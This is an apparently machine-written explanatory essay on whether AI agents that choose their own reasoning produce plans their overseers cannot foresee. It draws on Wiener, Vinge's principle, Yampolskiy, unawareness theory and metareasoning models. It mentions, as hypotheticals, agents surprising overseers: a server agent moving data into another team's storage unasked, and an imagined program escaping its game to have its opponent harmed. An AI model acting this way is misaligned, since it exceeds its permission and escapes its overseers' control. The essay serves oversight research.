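# Self-chosen reasoning and the plans an overseer cannot foresee

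## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages, with little supervision. Many recent agents also decide how to think about a task, including where to begin, how long to continue, and when to stop and act. According to an argument in AI safety, this freedom makes their plans harder to foresee than those of a system that follows a fixed procedure, because the agents' actions depend on internal choices that nobody can list in advance.

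*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates those choices with an agent working on a mathematical proof. The main argument looks sound, but it depends on a lemma (a smaller result used in the proof) that nobody has verified. The agent can work on the lemma, ask a second worker (another model call with its own instructions) to check the argument, or look for a different proof. Each option uses part of a limited computing budget, so the agent may not be able to do all three.

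Now suppose the lemma is false as written and needs one extra condition. If the agent works through the lemma itself, it may find the error, add the condition and submit a sound proof. If it asks a second worker to check the lemma, the worker may mistakenly approve it, and the agent may submit a flawed proof. If it drops the approach, it may submit something that doesn't use the lemma. The same agent working on the same problem can therefore produce different results depending on what it chooses to do next.

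A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final answer or action. A computation is a single step of thinking within a run, such as trying the lemma, simulating a chess move or opening a new subproblem. The reasoning path is the ordered sequence of computations and their results. The plan is the sequence of outward actions that the agent settles on as a result of this reasoning. In the proof case the plan is short (submit this text), while an agent that maintains a company's servers might settle on several hundred commands. An overseer is the person, group or program responsible for knowing what the agent may do and for stopping it if necessary. Overseers mostly care about plans, and they care about reasoning paths because those paths produce the plans.

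Metareasoning is deciding which computation to perform next and when to stop thinking and act. Dahal and colleagues, who work at Meta, built a system that separates it from the ordinary work. Workers attempt proofs or write code. A controller reads their results, drafts possible next steps, weighs these against the remaining budget and sends out new instructions. It also chooses which earlier results each worker sees. In the lemma case, the controller might judge that the whole proof depends on the doubtful lemma, and so order a check of it rather than another full attempt. If the check fails, the controller may turn to another approach in the next round. In the main tests, a run could use up to 100 model calls on reasoning problems and 1,200 on a benchmark of rebuilding computer programs, which allows for many such decisions. Even when a run has already stored a correct proof, the controller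 may submit a flawed revision of it.

The agent in the example chooses what to think about (the lemma or the main argument), how long to think (one attempt at the lemma or twenty) and which subproblems to take on (for instance, whether to split the lemma into cases and send each to its own worker). An agent can have some of these freedoms without the others. For example, a program could be required to spend exactly ten minutes on every problem but choose what to think about, or get its list of subproblems from a human but decide how long to spend on each.

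A fixed procedure is a method whose order, depth, number of branches and stopping point someone sets before seeing the problem. "Write ten proofs, grade them all, submit the one with the best grade" is a fixed procedure. The content of the proofs may be surprising, but the steps are known in advance. In a self-directed agent, the agent's own intermediate results determine what it computes next and when it stops. Many real systems fall between the two. Classical game-playing programs, as Hay, Russell and colleagues note in *Selecting Computations* (2012), typically explore moves in a fixed order and to a limited depth, but they also prune, skipping branches they identify as irrelevant.

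Most of the agents now in question run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numerical weights. After training on vast amounts of writing, it produces text piece by piece. A chain of thought is text the model writes as working before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought, whose length the model chooses, often by rewarding it when the final answer is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" at once and then found a way to make every line fit. A reasoning model went through the lines, tried out a pencil (which nobody had told it to consider),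 coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. When a reasoning model works alone, its metareasoning is about its own chain of thought. Dahal and colleagues point out that in an agent like the one with the lemma, it is about all the work the run has produced so far.

### The argument in five premises

Ilya Sutskever, formerly the chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a popular version of the argument in a conference talk: "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). Dastin illustrates it with AlphaGo, the Go program that surprised experts with its 37th move in a 2016 game and went on to beat the champion Lee Sedol. Sutskever's example was the best chess programs, whose play the best human players cannot predict.

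The trouble with the slogan is that it is about the amount of reasoning, and a fixed procedure can do an enormous amount of reasoning. The argument at issue is about who, or what, directs it. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A self-directed agent picks each computation in the light of earlier results.
2. The possible reasoning paths are too many for anyone to list.
3. Nobody can work out which path the agent will actually take more cheaply than by running the agent.
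4. Different reasoning paths lead to different plans.
5. An overseer who can neither list the plans nor predict them cannot foresee them.

Conclusion: compared with a fixed procedure, self-direction enlarges the set of plans that an overseer cannot foresee.

An overseer who wants to know what an agent will do has two obvious options, to list every possibility beforehand or to predict the one that will occur. Premise 2, about the number of possibilities, rules out listing, and premise 3, about the resources prediction takes, rules out predicting. But both premises are about reasoning paths, and the overseer needs to foresee plans, so the argument needs premise 4 to link the two. The strong reading of premise 4 is that almost any difference in the path changes the plan, and the weak reading is that some differences do. The size of the enlargement in the conclusion depends on which reading is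 true. Premise 5 then assumes that listing and predicting are the only ways to foresee a plan.

Premise 3 rules out only a shortcut for predicting which path the agent takes. Anyone with a copy of the agent and enough computing power can still find out by running it.

The conclusion compares self-chosen reasoning with fixed procedures, but none of the five premises is about fixed procedures. The argument therefore needs a further premise that a fixed procedure does better in at least one respect, perhaps because an overseer can write down its branches in advance. The argument also does not show that the unforeseen plans are harmful. A proof that surprises everyone may be correct, and its overseer would presumably be glad to have it. Each premise could fail on its own, so the following sections test them in turn.

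### Where the argument comes from

No single author seems to have stated the whole argument in this form. It combines ideas from several literatures, and the people who developed those ideas often had other aims.

The worry about foresight is the oldest of these ideas. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. The article carries a warning beneath its title that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". Wiener's evidence was a draughts program that used the record of past games to adjust how heavily it counted factors such as the value and mobility of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it. In a passage very close to premise 3, Wiener granted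 that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but doubted that they could do so in "substantially less time than the time required for operation of the machine".

Wiener also saw that the delay matters to an overseer because designers lose sight of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions and may not foresee a bad consequence in time to intervene. In one of the article's examples, a factory owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Still, the surprises Wiener had in mind came from the machine's speed and its learning between games. A machine that chooses its own line of thought within a single run goes beyond these cases.

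That step began as a way to avoid wasting computing time on exploring unpromising moves to great depth. As Hay and colleagues recount, Matheson observed in 1968 that choosing what to compute is itself a decision, which one can analyse with ordinary decision theory by asking how much each computation would improve the final choice on average. I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea that year for controlling search in chess, and later used the name "Type II rationality" for agents that solve this problem optimally before they act. On this view, checking the lemma is useful only if the result could change which proof the agent submits, and the agent should check it only if the expected gain outweighs the computing time required. Later researchers turned the idea into a formal model. Premise 1, which is the first step towards a problem in the safety argument, therefore describes what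 these researchers were trying to build.

More recent writing on unpredictability mostly argues from the gap in ability between the agent and its overseer. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligent system, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy allows that the outcome may be predictable even where the actions are not, a combination known as Vingean uncertainty. This proof differs from the argument about self-chosen reasoning, because it would apply equally to a superintelligent system that followed a fixed procedure and does not apply to a self-directed agent that is no cleverer than its overseer. Yampolskiy also quotes a suggestion closer to that argument, that an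 AI less able than humans might still be unpredictable if it searched parts of the space of options that humans find hard to handle.

The closest existing idea is probably "trajectory uncertainty", from *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on how people and AI agents work together. Lou and colleagues argue that an agent's course of action takes shape during execution, as intermediate results redirect it, and that nobody can fully resolve the uncertainty before the course is complete. They contrast this with older symbolic planners, which worked within a predefined space of states and a set of actions that one could list. Their idea covers most of premise 1 and much of the two premises about listing and predicting. But their trajectories are mainly sequences of outward steps, such as using a tool or delegating a task, and they do not separate the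 path of thought from the plan that results.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) contains a theorem related to premise 3. For any agent that is autonomous in the paper's sense, there is at least one non-trivial property for which no algorithm can tell, for every possible starting state, whether the agent and its environment will ever reach a state with that property. This limit on what algorithms can decide over an unlimited future differs from premise 3, which concerns the resources needed to predict one run.

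Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, arrives at a similar worry from outward behaviour alone, whereas the five premises begin with how the agent thinks. Developers can identify harmful single actions and exclude them, and combining a few harmless actions is not much riskier than taking them individually. But nobody can be certain about a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions. Osogami therefore proposes regulating agents by how many consecutive steps they may take on their own. In the simplest version, sequences of up to T steps count as low-risk once people know that sequences of up to T − 1 steps carry very low risk. A regulator could apply that rule without any view about the agent's thinking.

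## What makes a plan unforeseeable

A plan can escape an overseer's foresight in three ways. It is *unexpected* if the overseer had it on a list of possible plans but thought it unlikely. It is *unlisted* if it was missing from the list, but the overseer would have understood it immediately if someone had suggested it. It is *unrecognisable* if the overseer would fail to see that it works even after reading a description of it. An overseer can write a rule in advance against an unexpected plan. An unlisted plan may not be covered by any such rule, but someone who reads it before the agent carries it out can still judge it. Reading an unrecognisable plan beforehand may not help either.

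Two players can fill the nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board in at most 362,880 orders, and any laptop can list them. A human facing a program that plays perfectly may not know which of several equally good moves it will pick, but every move it could make is on that list and the human can recognise it. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment to which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed heavily, points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), an otherwise pessimistic paper, accepts that people can fully verify a static program of this kind from its source code.

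The Arbital entry notes, however, that the list of moves is complete only if the program can do nothing except move. In a fanciful case, the program could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, an option that no list of squares would include.

*Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The rules of chess generate every legal move (20 of them at the start), so a single move by Deep Blue could be unexpected but not unlisted. It is less clear whether a plan, which in chess is a sequence of moves, counts as listed. The rules generate every sequence too, but nobody has time to write them all out, and someone preparing for the game may never think of giving up a rook for an attack that succeeds nine moves later. For that person, the plan is unlisted. An amateur who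 saw it written down might notice only the lost rook, and would find the plan unrecognisable, at least until somebody played through the moves. A plan's grade therefore depends on who the overseer is and how long they have to look.

Arbital gives the clearest example of an unrecognisable plan, in which an 11th-century reader wants to cool a house. This reader would understand running cold river water over the house's surfaces, but wouldn't see how the air conditioner in a sketch could cool it unless somebody explained it or switched one on. The reader may be as clever as the engineer who drew the sketch, but doesn't know the facts that make the machine work, such as that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates.

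### Vinge's Principle and Vingean uncertainty

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, which quotes Vinge's recollection, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky and others generalized the difficulty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves without a machine's help.

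Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would play to win. As it got better, they could be surer that it would succeed, even as its exact moves became harder to predict, a combination known as Vingean uncertainty.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turn at any junction but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. Another example is a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to predict either man's next move can only guess at the best move, so the guess is the same for both. The weak player's belief that Kasparov is better affects only the prediction of who will win.

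The prediction about the airport depends on knowing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. Someone who did not know all three could not make it confidently. An overseer who is unsure of an agent's goal is therefore unsure of both its actions and their outcome.

Readers commenting on the essay questioned how remarkable this is. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole. Another replied that knowing the probability of every bounce is enough to calculate where the ball ends up, but predicting the result of Kasparov's game from the probabilities of his moves also requires knowing that he is trying to win. A third compared the driver to a thermostat, which holds a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will come on. This comparison seems right, and it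 means that Vingean uncertainty requires only a system that adjusts its actions to reach a known result, not great intelligence.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The reply about Kasparov depends on a distinction that Arbital illustrates with an imaginary opponent. Suppose that on each turn an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the observer has no idea which is best, each gets 5%. These probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% chance are played 5% of the time. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, chooses each move at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer has exactly the same expectations about the next move of both players, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

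Suppose a game has ten critical turns, each with 20 legal moves, only one of which avoids defeat. Deep Blue finds that move nearly every time. RandomBlue finds all ten with probability (1/20)^10, or about one in ten trillion. Yet on each turn the observer assigned every move a 5% probability for both players. For Deep Blue, this is the observer's probability that the move is the best one, since Deep Blue will play whichever move is best, while for RandomBlue it is the probability of picking the move at random, regardless of its quality.

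An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the best move and would therefore know what Deep Blue was going to do. The only reason a limited observer's probabilities for single moves don't determine the outcome is that the observer cannot calculate where the moves lead.

The players also differ in what a surprise means. Imagine that the observer sees a possible queen sacrifice and thinks there is a 2% chance that it is sound. If it is sound, Deep Blue will play it with probability 90%, and if it is unsound, with probability 0.1%. The observer should then expect the sacrifice with probability

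0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9%. If Deep Blue plays it, the chance that it is sound rises to 0.018/0.019, which is about 95%. RandomBlue also plays the sacrifice 1.9% of the time, but it does so whether or not the move is sound, so the chance of soundness stays at 2%. The same unlikely move tells the observer to expect defeat from Deep Blue and an easy win against RandomBlue.

Arbital explains that Deep Blue picks a move only when it rates that move above all the others. When it picks a move the observer thought improbable, that is evidence that the move is better than the observer believed. A random move would not be such evidence, because random changes to a sensible plan usually make it worse. A competent agent's surprising choices usually serve the agent's goal, which benefits the overseer only if the overseer shares that goal.

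RandomBlue is also a counterexample to Yampolskiy's rule of thumb for estimating surprise, which treats it as proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue's moves are as hard for the observer to predict as Deep Blue's, but RandomBlue is a far worse player. Likewise, an agent that chose what to think about by rolling dice would be hard to predict, but this would not be a sign of competence. Evidence that a self-directed agent varies from run to run therefore doesn't show whether the variation is noise or skill.

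### Searching where the overseer does not look

Vinge's Principle explains unpredictability by superior intelligence. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses a broader term, "cognitive uncontainability", for situations in which people can't effectively imagine or search the agent's options, so the agent can do things they did not think of. This is roughly the condition for unlisted plans. The condition for unrecognisable plans is "strong" cognitive uncontainability, where the agent can use facts that people lack.

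Both are more likely in what Arbital calls rich domains, where more computing power keeps improving on the best solution so far, at least slightly. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because a player can explore all of it. A problem also isn't rich if its only good solution is out of computational reach and its other solutions are all equally bad, since a smarter agent would do no better than a human. Arbital considers human psychology rich, which is one reason to worry about agents that can persuade people.

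Superior intelligence is the classic source of uncontainability, but less able AIs can also surprise people by searching where people find it hard to follow. Yampolskiy quotes this point from Arbital, whose contributors suggest that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this pattern.

An agent that chooses its own line of thought can produce a plan its overseers did not foresee, even if it is less capable than they are, because it may look where they would not. Deep Blue's surprises, by contrast, can be explained by the scale of its systematic search, without supposing that it chose its own line of thought. It evaluated 200 million possible moves a second, according to The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*. An agent that maintains a company's servers might be worse at the job than the staff and still surprise them. Asked to free up disk space,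 it might read through years of old configuration files, which no member of staff would bother to do, find a forgotten link to another team's storage, and move the data there. Any administrator would understand the plan on seeing it, but none would have anticipated it.

A fixed procedure could have found the same link if someone had programmed it to read old configuration files. But then the overseer could have learned from the program where it would look, and read those files first. When the agent decides during the run to look there, the overseer has no such warning. Self-direction could therefore make a plan harder to foresee even without any advantage in intelligence, although an agent that always chose to look where the staff would look would hardly surprise them.

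A less capable agent may even be harder to predict in one respect. An observer can be confident that Deep Blue will win without foreseeing its moves, but the server agent's overseer can foresee neither the plan nor whether it will work.

### Yampolskiy's proof, step by step

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when its goals are known. Laid out in steps, the proof by contradiction runs as follows:

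1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Anyone who can predict those decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Step 3 is the weak point. If nothing in the process is random, somebody with a copy of the system can run it on the same input, learn its decision, and make the same one. This matches the superintelligence's choices without making the person any smarter. The person and the computer together are as smart as the superintelligence, but that doesn't contradict step 4, which is about persons. A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle raises much the same objection, asking whether people couldn't work through Deep Blue's computations on paper. They could,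 given an enormous amount of time. The entry's claim already allows for this because it covers only prediction without machine aid, and Yampolskiy's proof needs the same limit. The proof doesn't address whether any method of prediction is quicker than running the system.

Another problem with step 3 is that recognising a good answer can be easier than finding one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Suppose a weaker program gives an overseer ten candidate plans, one of which is clearly the best. The overseer can predict that a more capable agent will choose that plan, even though the overseer could never have come up with it. This works only if the right plan is among the candidates and is of a kind that people can check. The 11th-century reader would have rejected the air conditioner, and people often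 can't check a chess move because judging it may take as much search as finding it.

Even if every step of the proof holds, it shows only that a person can't accurately predict all of a system's decisions, and so will get at least one wrong. An overseer might still predict 99 decisions out of 100, or every decision the system makes in a game like tic-tac-toe. Yampolskiy accepts that the result doesn't rule out better-than-random statistical prediction. The proof also gives no reason to think that a decision the overseer gets wrong will be the one that matters, though it might be.

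### Giving probability to what one cannot name

An overseer who can't list all of an agent's possible plans might still want to estimate how likely the agent is to do something not on the list. Ordinary probability theory makes this awkward, because it starts from a complete set of possibilities and divides a total probability of 1 among them. Economists and philosophers who study *unawareness* have tried to relax the requirement that the set be complete.

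Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it zero probability. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), an agent is aware of an event if and only if it is aware of the event not happening. An overseer who is certain that an agent will not touch the backups has considered the possibility that it will, whereas an overseer who never thought about the backups has not assigned that possibility any probability.

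Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), use a broad notion of awareness, in which people are aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists were unaware of the greenhouse effect because they lacked the science, while someone choosing a career may overlook its effects on health through inattention. Both kinds of unawareness have much the same effect for an overseer, because a plan that would have occurred to them after another hour's thought is still missing from their list when the agent acts.

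What should happen to the old probabilities once somebody discovers a new possibility? The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back and sinking, but could not have considered finding a new continent. Their answer is that probability moves to the new possibility proportionally from the old ones, so that the ratios among the old ones stay as they were. If A and B are mutually exclusive possibilities already on the list, P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then

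P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the overseer of the server agent expected it to delete temporary files (50%), compress old logs (30%) or ask for more storage (20%). The overseer then learns that the agent could also move data to another team's disks, and assigns this option a probability of 20%. The other three shrink to 40%, 24% and 16%, which keeps them in the ratio 5:3:2. The rule does not determine the 20%, so the overseer has to find it some other way.

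Steele and Stefánsson show that the rule cannot hold in general. Suppose you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when they claimed to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely *relative to* an innocent friendship, both of which were already on your list. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxed the original model in another way, so that a discovery can rule out possibilities that once seemed possible. An overseer who discovers an unlisted plan may therefore have to reassess the whole list as well as add the new plan.

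Before a discovery, the natural way to allow for it is to add a catch-all entry that stands for "something else". *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a consequence called "none of the above" to the known ones. With two acts and two known consequences, each act can then turn out in three ways, which makes nine possible states of the world. Four of them can be fully described. The combined probability of the other five is the probability of discovering something new.

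The catch-all can differ from one act to another. Karni and Vierø compare the familiar route from Spain to India around the Cape of Good Hope with an untried route to the west. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the familiar route gives a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of sinking, and the western route gives a 60% chance of arriving, a 10% chance of sinking and a 30% chance of something else. If arriving is worth 1, sinking 0 and the unknown result *u*, the familiar route has an expected value of 0.9 and the western one 0.6 + 0.3*u*. The western route is better only if *u* is greater than 1, which means the traveller values the unknown result above a safe arrival in India.

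The argument's comparison between agents fits this form well. An overseer can hold that a self-directed agent has a 10% chance of settling on an unlisted plan, and a fixed procedure only 1%, without being able to name one. To that extent premise 5 is too strong, since someone who can neither list nor predict the plans may still foresee how often surprises will occur. But the 10% needs a basis, most plausibly a record of earlier surprises in similar work, and such records need careful reading. Karni and Vierø observe that each newly mapped region of the Earth left fewer to discover, whereas the discovery of atoms or of the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had thought to ask. The forgotten storage link could be either kind of discovery, so the catch-all should shrink if the link was the last of its kind and grow if it revealed that nobody knows what the old files contain.

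Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all can mean every other way the world might be, since nobody could grasp all the possibilities and then subtract the known ones. They allow a more modest "subjective" catch-all for whatever a person suspects they have left out. Their example is a policy-maker deciding whether to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The policy-maker might favour the scheme under every outcome they can describe and still reject it because of how likely and how bad they think the undescribed outcomes are. Similarly, an overseer could reasonably decline to deploy an agent even though every plan on the list is acceptable.

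A catch-all is of limited use because no filter can search an agent's commands for "something else", and a 10% chance of an unlisted plan could be a 10% chance of a harmless oddity or of a disaster. It also doesn't help overseers who don't suspect that anything is missing. And it covers only plans outside the list, while the gap may be inside an existing entry. Steele and Stefánsson call the discovery of such a gap *refinement*, as opposed to *expansion*. For example, "delete temporary files" looks like a single plan until someone notices that the only copy of the payroll data is in the temporary folder. Any list can be made complete with entries as vague as "the agent frees the disk space" and "the agent doesn't free the disk space", but a list is useful to overseers only if it separates the plans they would allow from the ones they would stop.

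## How an agent can choose its own computations

Researchers have a precise model of how an agent could choose each computation based on earlier results, as premise 1 requires. For small problems, they can use it to calculate exactly how long an agent will think and what it will think about first, both of which an overseer might want to know.

### The value of a computation

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a formal theory on Matheson and Good's idea that choosing what to compute is itself a decision. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain it with a chief executive who can act on an unpopular policy today or first spend a week simulating its effects. At any moment the executive has a default action, the one that looks best so far. The net value of the simulation is the utility of whatever the executive does after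 it, minus the utility of taking the default action now. If delay costs the same whichever action follows, this simplifies to

net value = expected benefit of a better choice − cost of the time.

At each step, the ideal agent performs the computation with the highest expected net value, until no computation has a positive expected net value. It then takes its default action.

Many computations are hard to value because they don't lead straight to a decision. A rough simulation may be useful mainly because it shows whether a detailed one is worth running, so its value depends on everything the executive might compute afterwards. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by valuing each computation as if it were the last.

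In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a 1990 paper that went online in 2013, Russell applied the shortcut to board games. Suppose the best move found so far has an estimated value of *a*, and the program could search further into a rival move. If p(x) is the probability density of the rival's new estimate, the expected benefit of the search is

∫ (x − a) p(x) dx, taken over values of x above *a*.

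Suppose the best move is worth 10 and the rival move looks worth 8. If a search step has a 10% chance of raising the rival's value to 13, and otherwise leaves it no higher than 10, its expected benefit is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A step that could raise the rival's value to at most 9.5 has no benefit, however much information it provides.

Russell tested the method at Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard form of fixed-depth search with pruning. Both programs evaluated positions the same way. Russell's program won six games and lost two against an opponent searching six moves deep, while examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games are too few to settle which program was stronger, but the roughly 60-fold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck. An earlier version had also beaten alpha-beta, even though Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree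 Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), called the assumption that each step is the last "untenable in general".

### Thinking as a decision problem

Hay and colleagues removed that assumption by treating a whole run of thinking as one decision problem. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the current state contains everything relevant to the next step. It has four parts:

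- A state is the sequence of results the agent has obtained so far.
- An action is either another computation or stopping.
- Each computation costs a fixed amount c.
- Stopping pays the expected utility of the option that looks best, given the results.

A metalevel policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next computation, or stops, from the results it has. Let N be the number of computations in a run, S_N the state in which the agent stops, and μ_i the expected utility of option i in that state. The value of a policy is then

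V = E[−cN + max μ_i(S_N)],

where E means the average over all the ways the run could go and max picks out the best option. For the agent with the doubtful lemma, the options are the proofs it could submit, c is the price of a model call, and the state might record that one attempt at the lemma failed and a second worker approved it.

Tuisov (2026) observes in *Search as Computation Allocation* that any finite procedure, even a fixed one, fits this model if its internal steps matter only through the resources they use and their effect on the final output. "Write ten proofs, grade them all, submit the best" is a metalevel policy whose next step depends only on how many steps it has already taken. A self-directed agent's policy can instead make the next computation depend on earlier results, which is all premise 1 requires.

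Tuisov proves that when the possible steps and results are finite in number, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, so the agent doesn't need to choose at random. An overseer who has such a policy and the results so far can predict the agent's next computation with certainty, but not yet the one after that, because it may depend on a result nobody has seen.

The model leaves out agents whose intermediate steps change the world, such as a server agent that switches off a service to see what breaks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies a related case in which the agent alternates between thinking and acting. In one example, a Mars rover plans its next move as a sandstorm approaches, and thinking for too long can cause damage.

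### How long the agent thinks

Hay and colleagues prove a limit on the average amount of thinking. For an optimal agent starting in state s,

E[N] ≤ (E[max U_i] − max μ_i(s)) / c,

where U_i is the true utility of option i. The expression in brackets is the value of perfect information, which is how much better the agent would choose, on average, if it learned the true utility of every option for free.

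An optimal agent does at least as well as it would by stopping at once, so its value is at least max μ_i(s). It also can't choose better than an agent with perfect information, so its value is at most E[max U_i] − cE[N]. Together, these limits imply that E[N] is at most (E[max U_i] − max μ_i(s))/c. If perfect information is worth £100 and each computation costs £1, the agent performs at most 100 computations on average.

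A single run can still last much longer than the average, as one of their examples shows. Option 1 succeeds half the time. Option 2 succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers these equally likely. The agent can simulate option 2 as often as it likes, and each simulated trial, or sample, is a success or a failure. An option's utility is its success rate, and the agent loses 0.005 of utility for each sample. The agent's beliefs about option 2 depend only on the lead, which is the number of successes minus the number of failures.

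| Lead | Chance that option 2 is the better option | Expected success rate of option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| −1 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/5 |

At this cost, the optimal agent keeps sampling until the lead reaches 2 or −2, then picks option 2 if the lead is 2 and option 1 if it is −2. The same rule is optimal for any cost between about 0.0044 and 0.0085.

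The first sample always breaks the tie, and the second either restores it or ends the run. Whichever success rate is true, the chance of one success and one failure in two samples is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, which appears to be a slip, but it doesn't affect their conclusion.) Each pair of samples therefore ends the run with probability 5/9, so the agent needs 9/5 pairs on average, or 3.6 samples. The chance that it needs more than ten samples is (4/9)^5, or about 1.7%, and the chance that it needs more than twenty is about 0.03%. There is no upper limit on the number of samples a run can take.

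The true average of 3.6 samples is well below the bound. With perfect information, the agent would choose option 2 when its rate is 2/3 and option 1 otherwise, for an average of 7/12. Without any information, it gets 1/2. Dividing the difference, 1/12, by 0.005 gives a bound of 16.7 samples.

A run can go on indefinitely because a tie returns the agent to exactly what it believed at the start. If a sample was worth taking then, it is worth taking now, however many the agent has already taken. Sampling must eventually stop if the agent instead starts out believing that option 2's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Each new sample then shifts its estimate less than earlier ones did, until no further sampling can be worth the cost. Hay and colleagues prove a limit of 1/(4c) − 3 samples in this case, which is 47 at the same cost of 0.005.

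An overseer who wants a guarantee can also impose one by giving the agent a budget. The remaining budget then becomes part of the state, and the agent may spend it differently from the start because it knows the budget will run out.

### What the agent thinks about first

Another example from Hay and colleagues concerns the order of thinking. An agent must choose one of three options:

- Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, with equal probability.
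- Option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability.
- The fallback has a known value.

Before the agent examines either option, option 1 is worth 0 on average and option 2 is worth 1 on average. The agent can take either option without examining it, or it can first find out the exact value of one or both. Each examination subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff.

Suppose the fallback is worth 0 and the agent examines option 1 first. If it finds 1.5, it does best to take it. If it finds −1.5, it takes option 2 unseen, for an average of 1, because paying to examine option 2 would be pointless when even 0.25 beats the fallback. The whole course of action is worth

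(1.5 + 1) / 2 − 0.2 = 1.05.

If the agent examines option 2 first and finds 1.75, it takes it. If it finds 0.25, it should also examine option 1, which gives (1.5 + 0.25) / 2 − 0.2 = 0.675. This course is worth

(1.75 + 0.675) / 2 − 0.2 = 1.0125.

So the agent begins with option 1. Now raise the fallback to 1 and leave everything else alone. If the agent examines option 1 and finds −1.5, it now gains by examining option 2 as well, since it can fall back on 1 if option 2 turns out badly. That gives (1.75 + 1) / 2 − 0.2 = 1.175, and beginning with option 1 is worth

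(1.5 + 1.175) / 2 − 0.2 = 1.1375.

If it begins with option 2 and finds 0.25, examining option 1 next gives (1.5 + 1) / 2 − 0.2 = 1.05, and the course is worth

(1.75 + 1.05) / 2 − 0.2 = 1.20.

The agent now begins with option 2, although the options and the effort needed to examine each one haven't changed. An observer who scored how much attention each option deserves, using only that option's possible values and the effort needed to examine it, would predict the same order in both cases and be wrong in one.

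A score of this kind works in a closely related problem. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman studied a searcher who pays to open boxes and may keep only a box that they have opened. He showed that each box has an index and that the best policy is to open boxes in descending order of index, as Fu, Li and Liu (2022) explain in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*. A box's index is the fallback value at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. For option 1, the index solves ½ × (1.5 − index) = 0.2, which gives 1.1. For option 2, it is 1.35. An agent that had to examine an option before taking it would therefore start with option 2.

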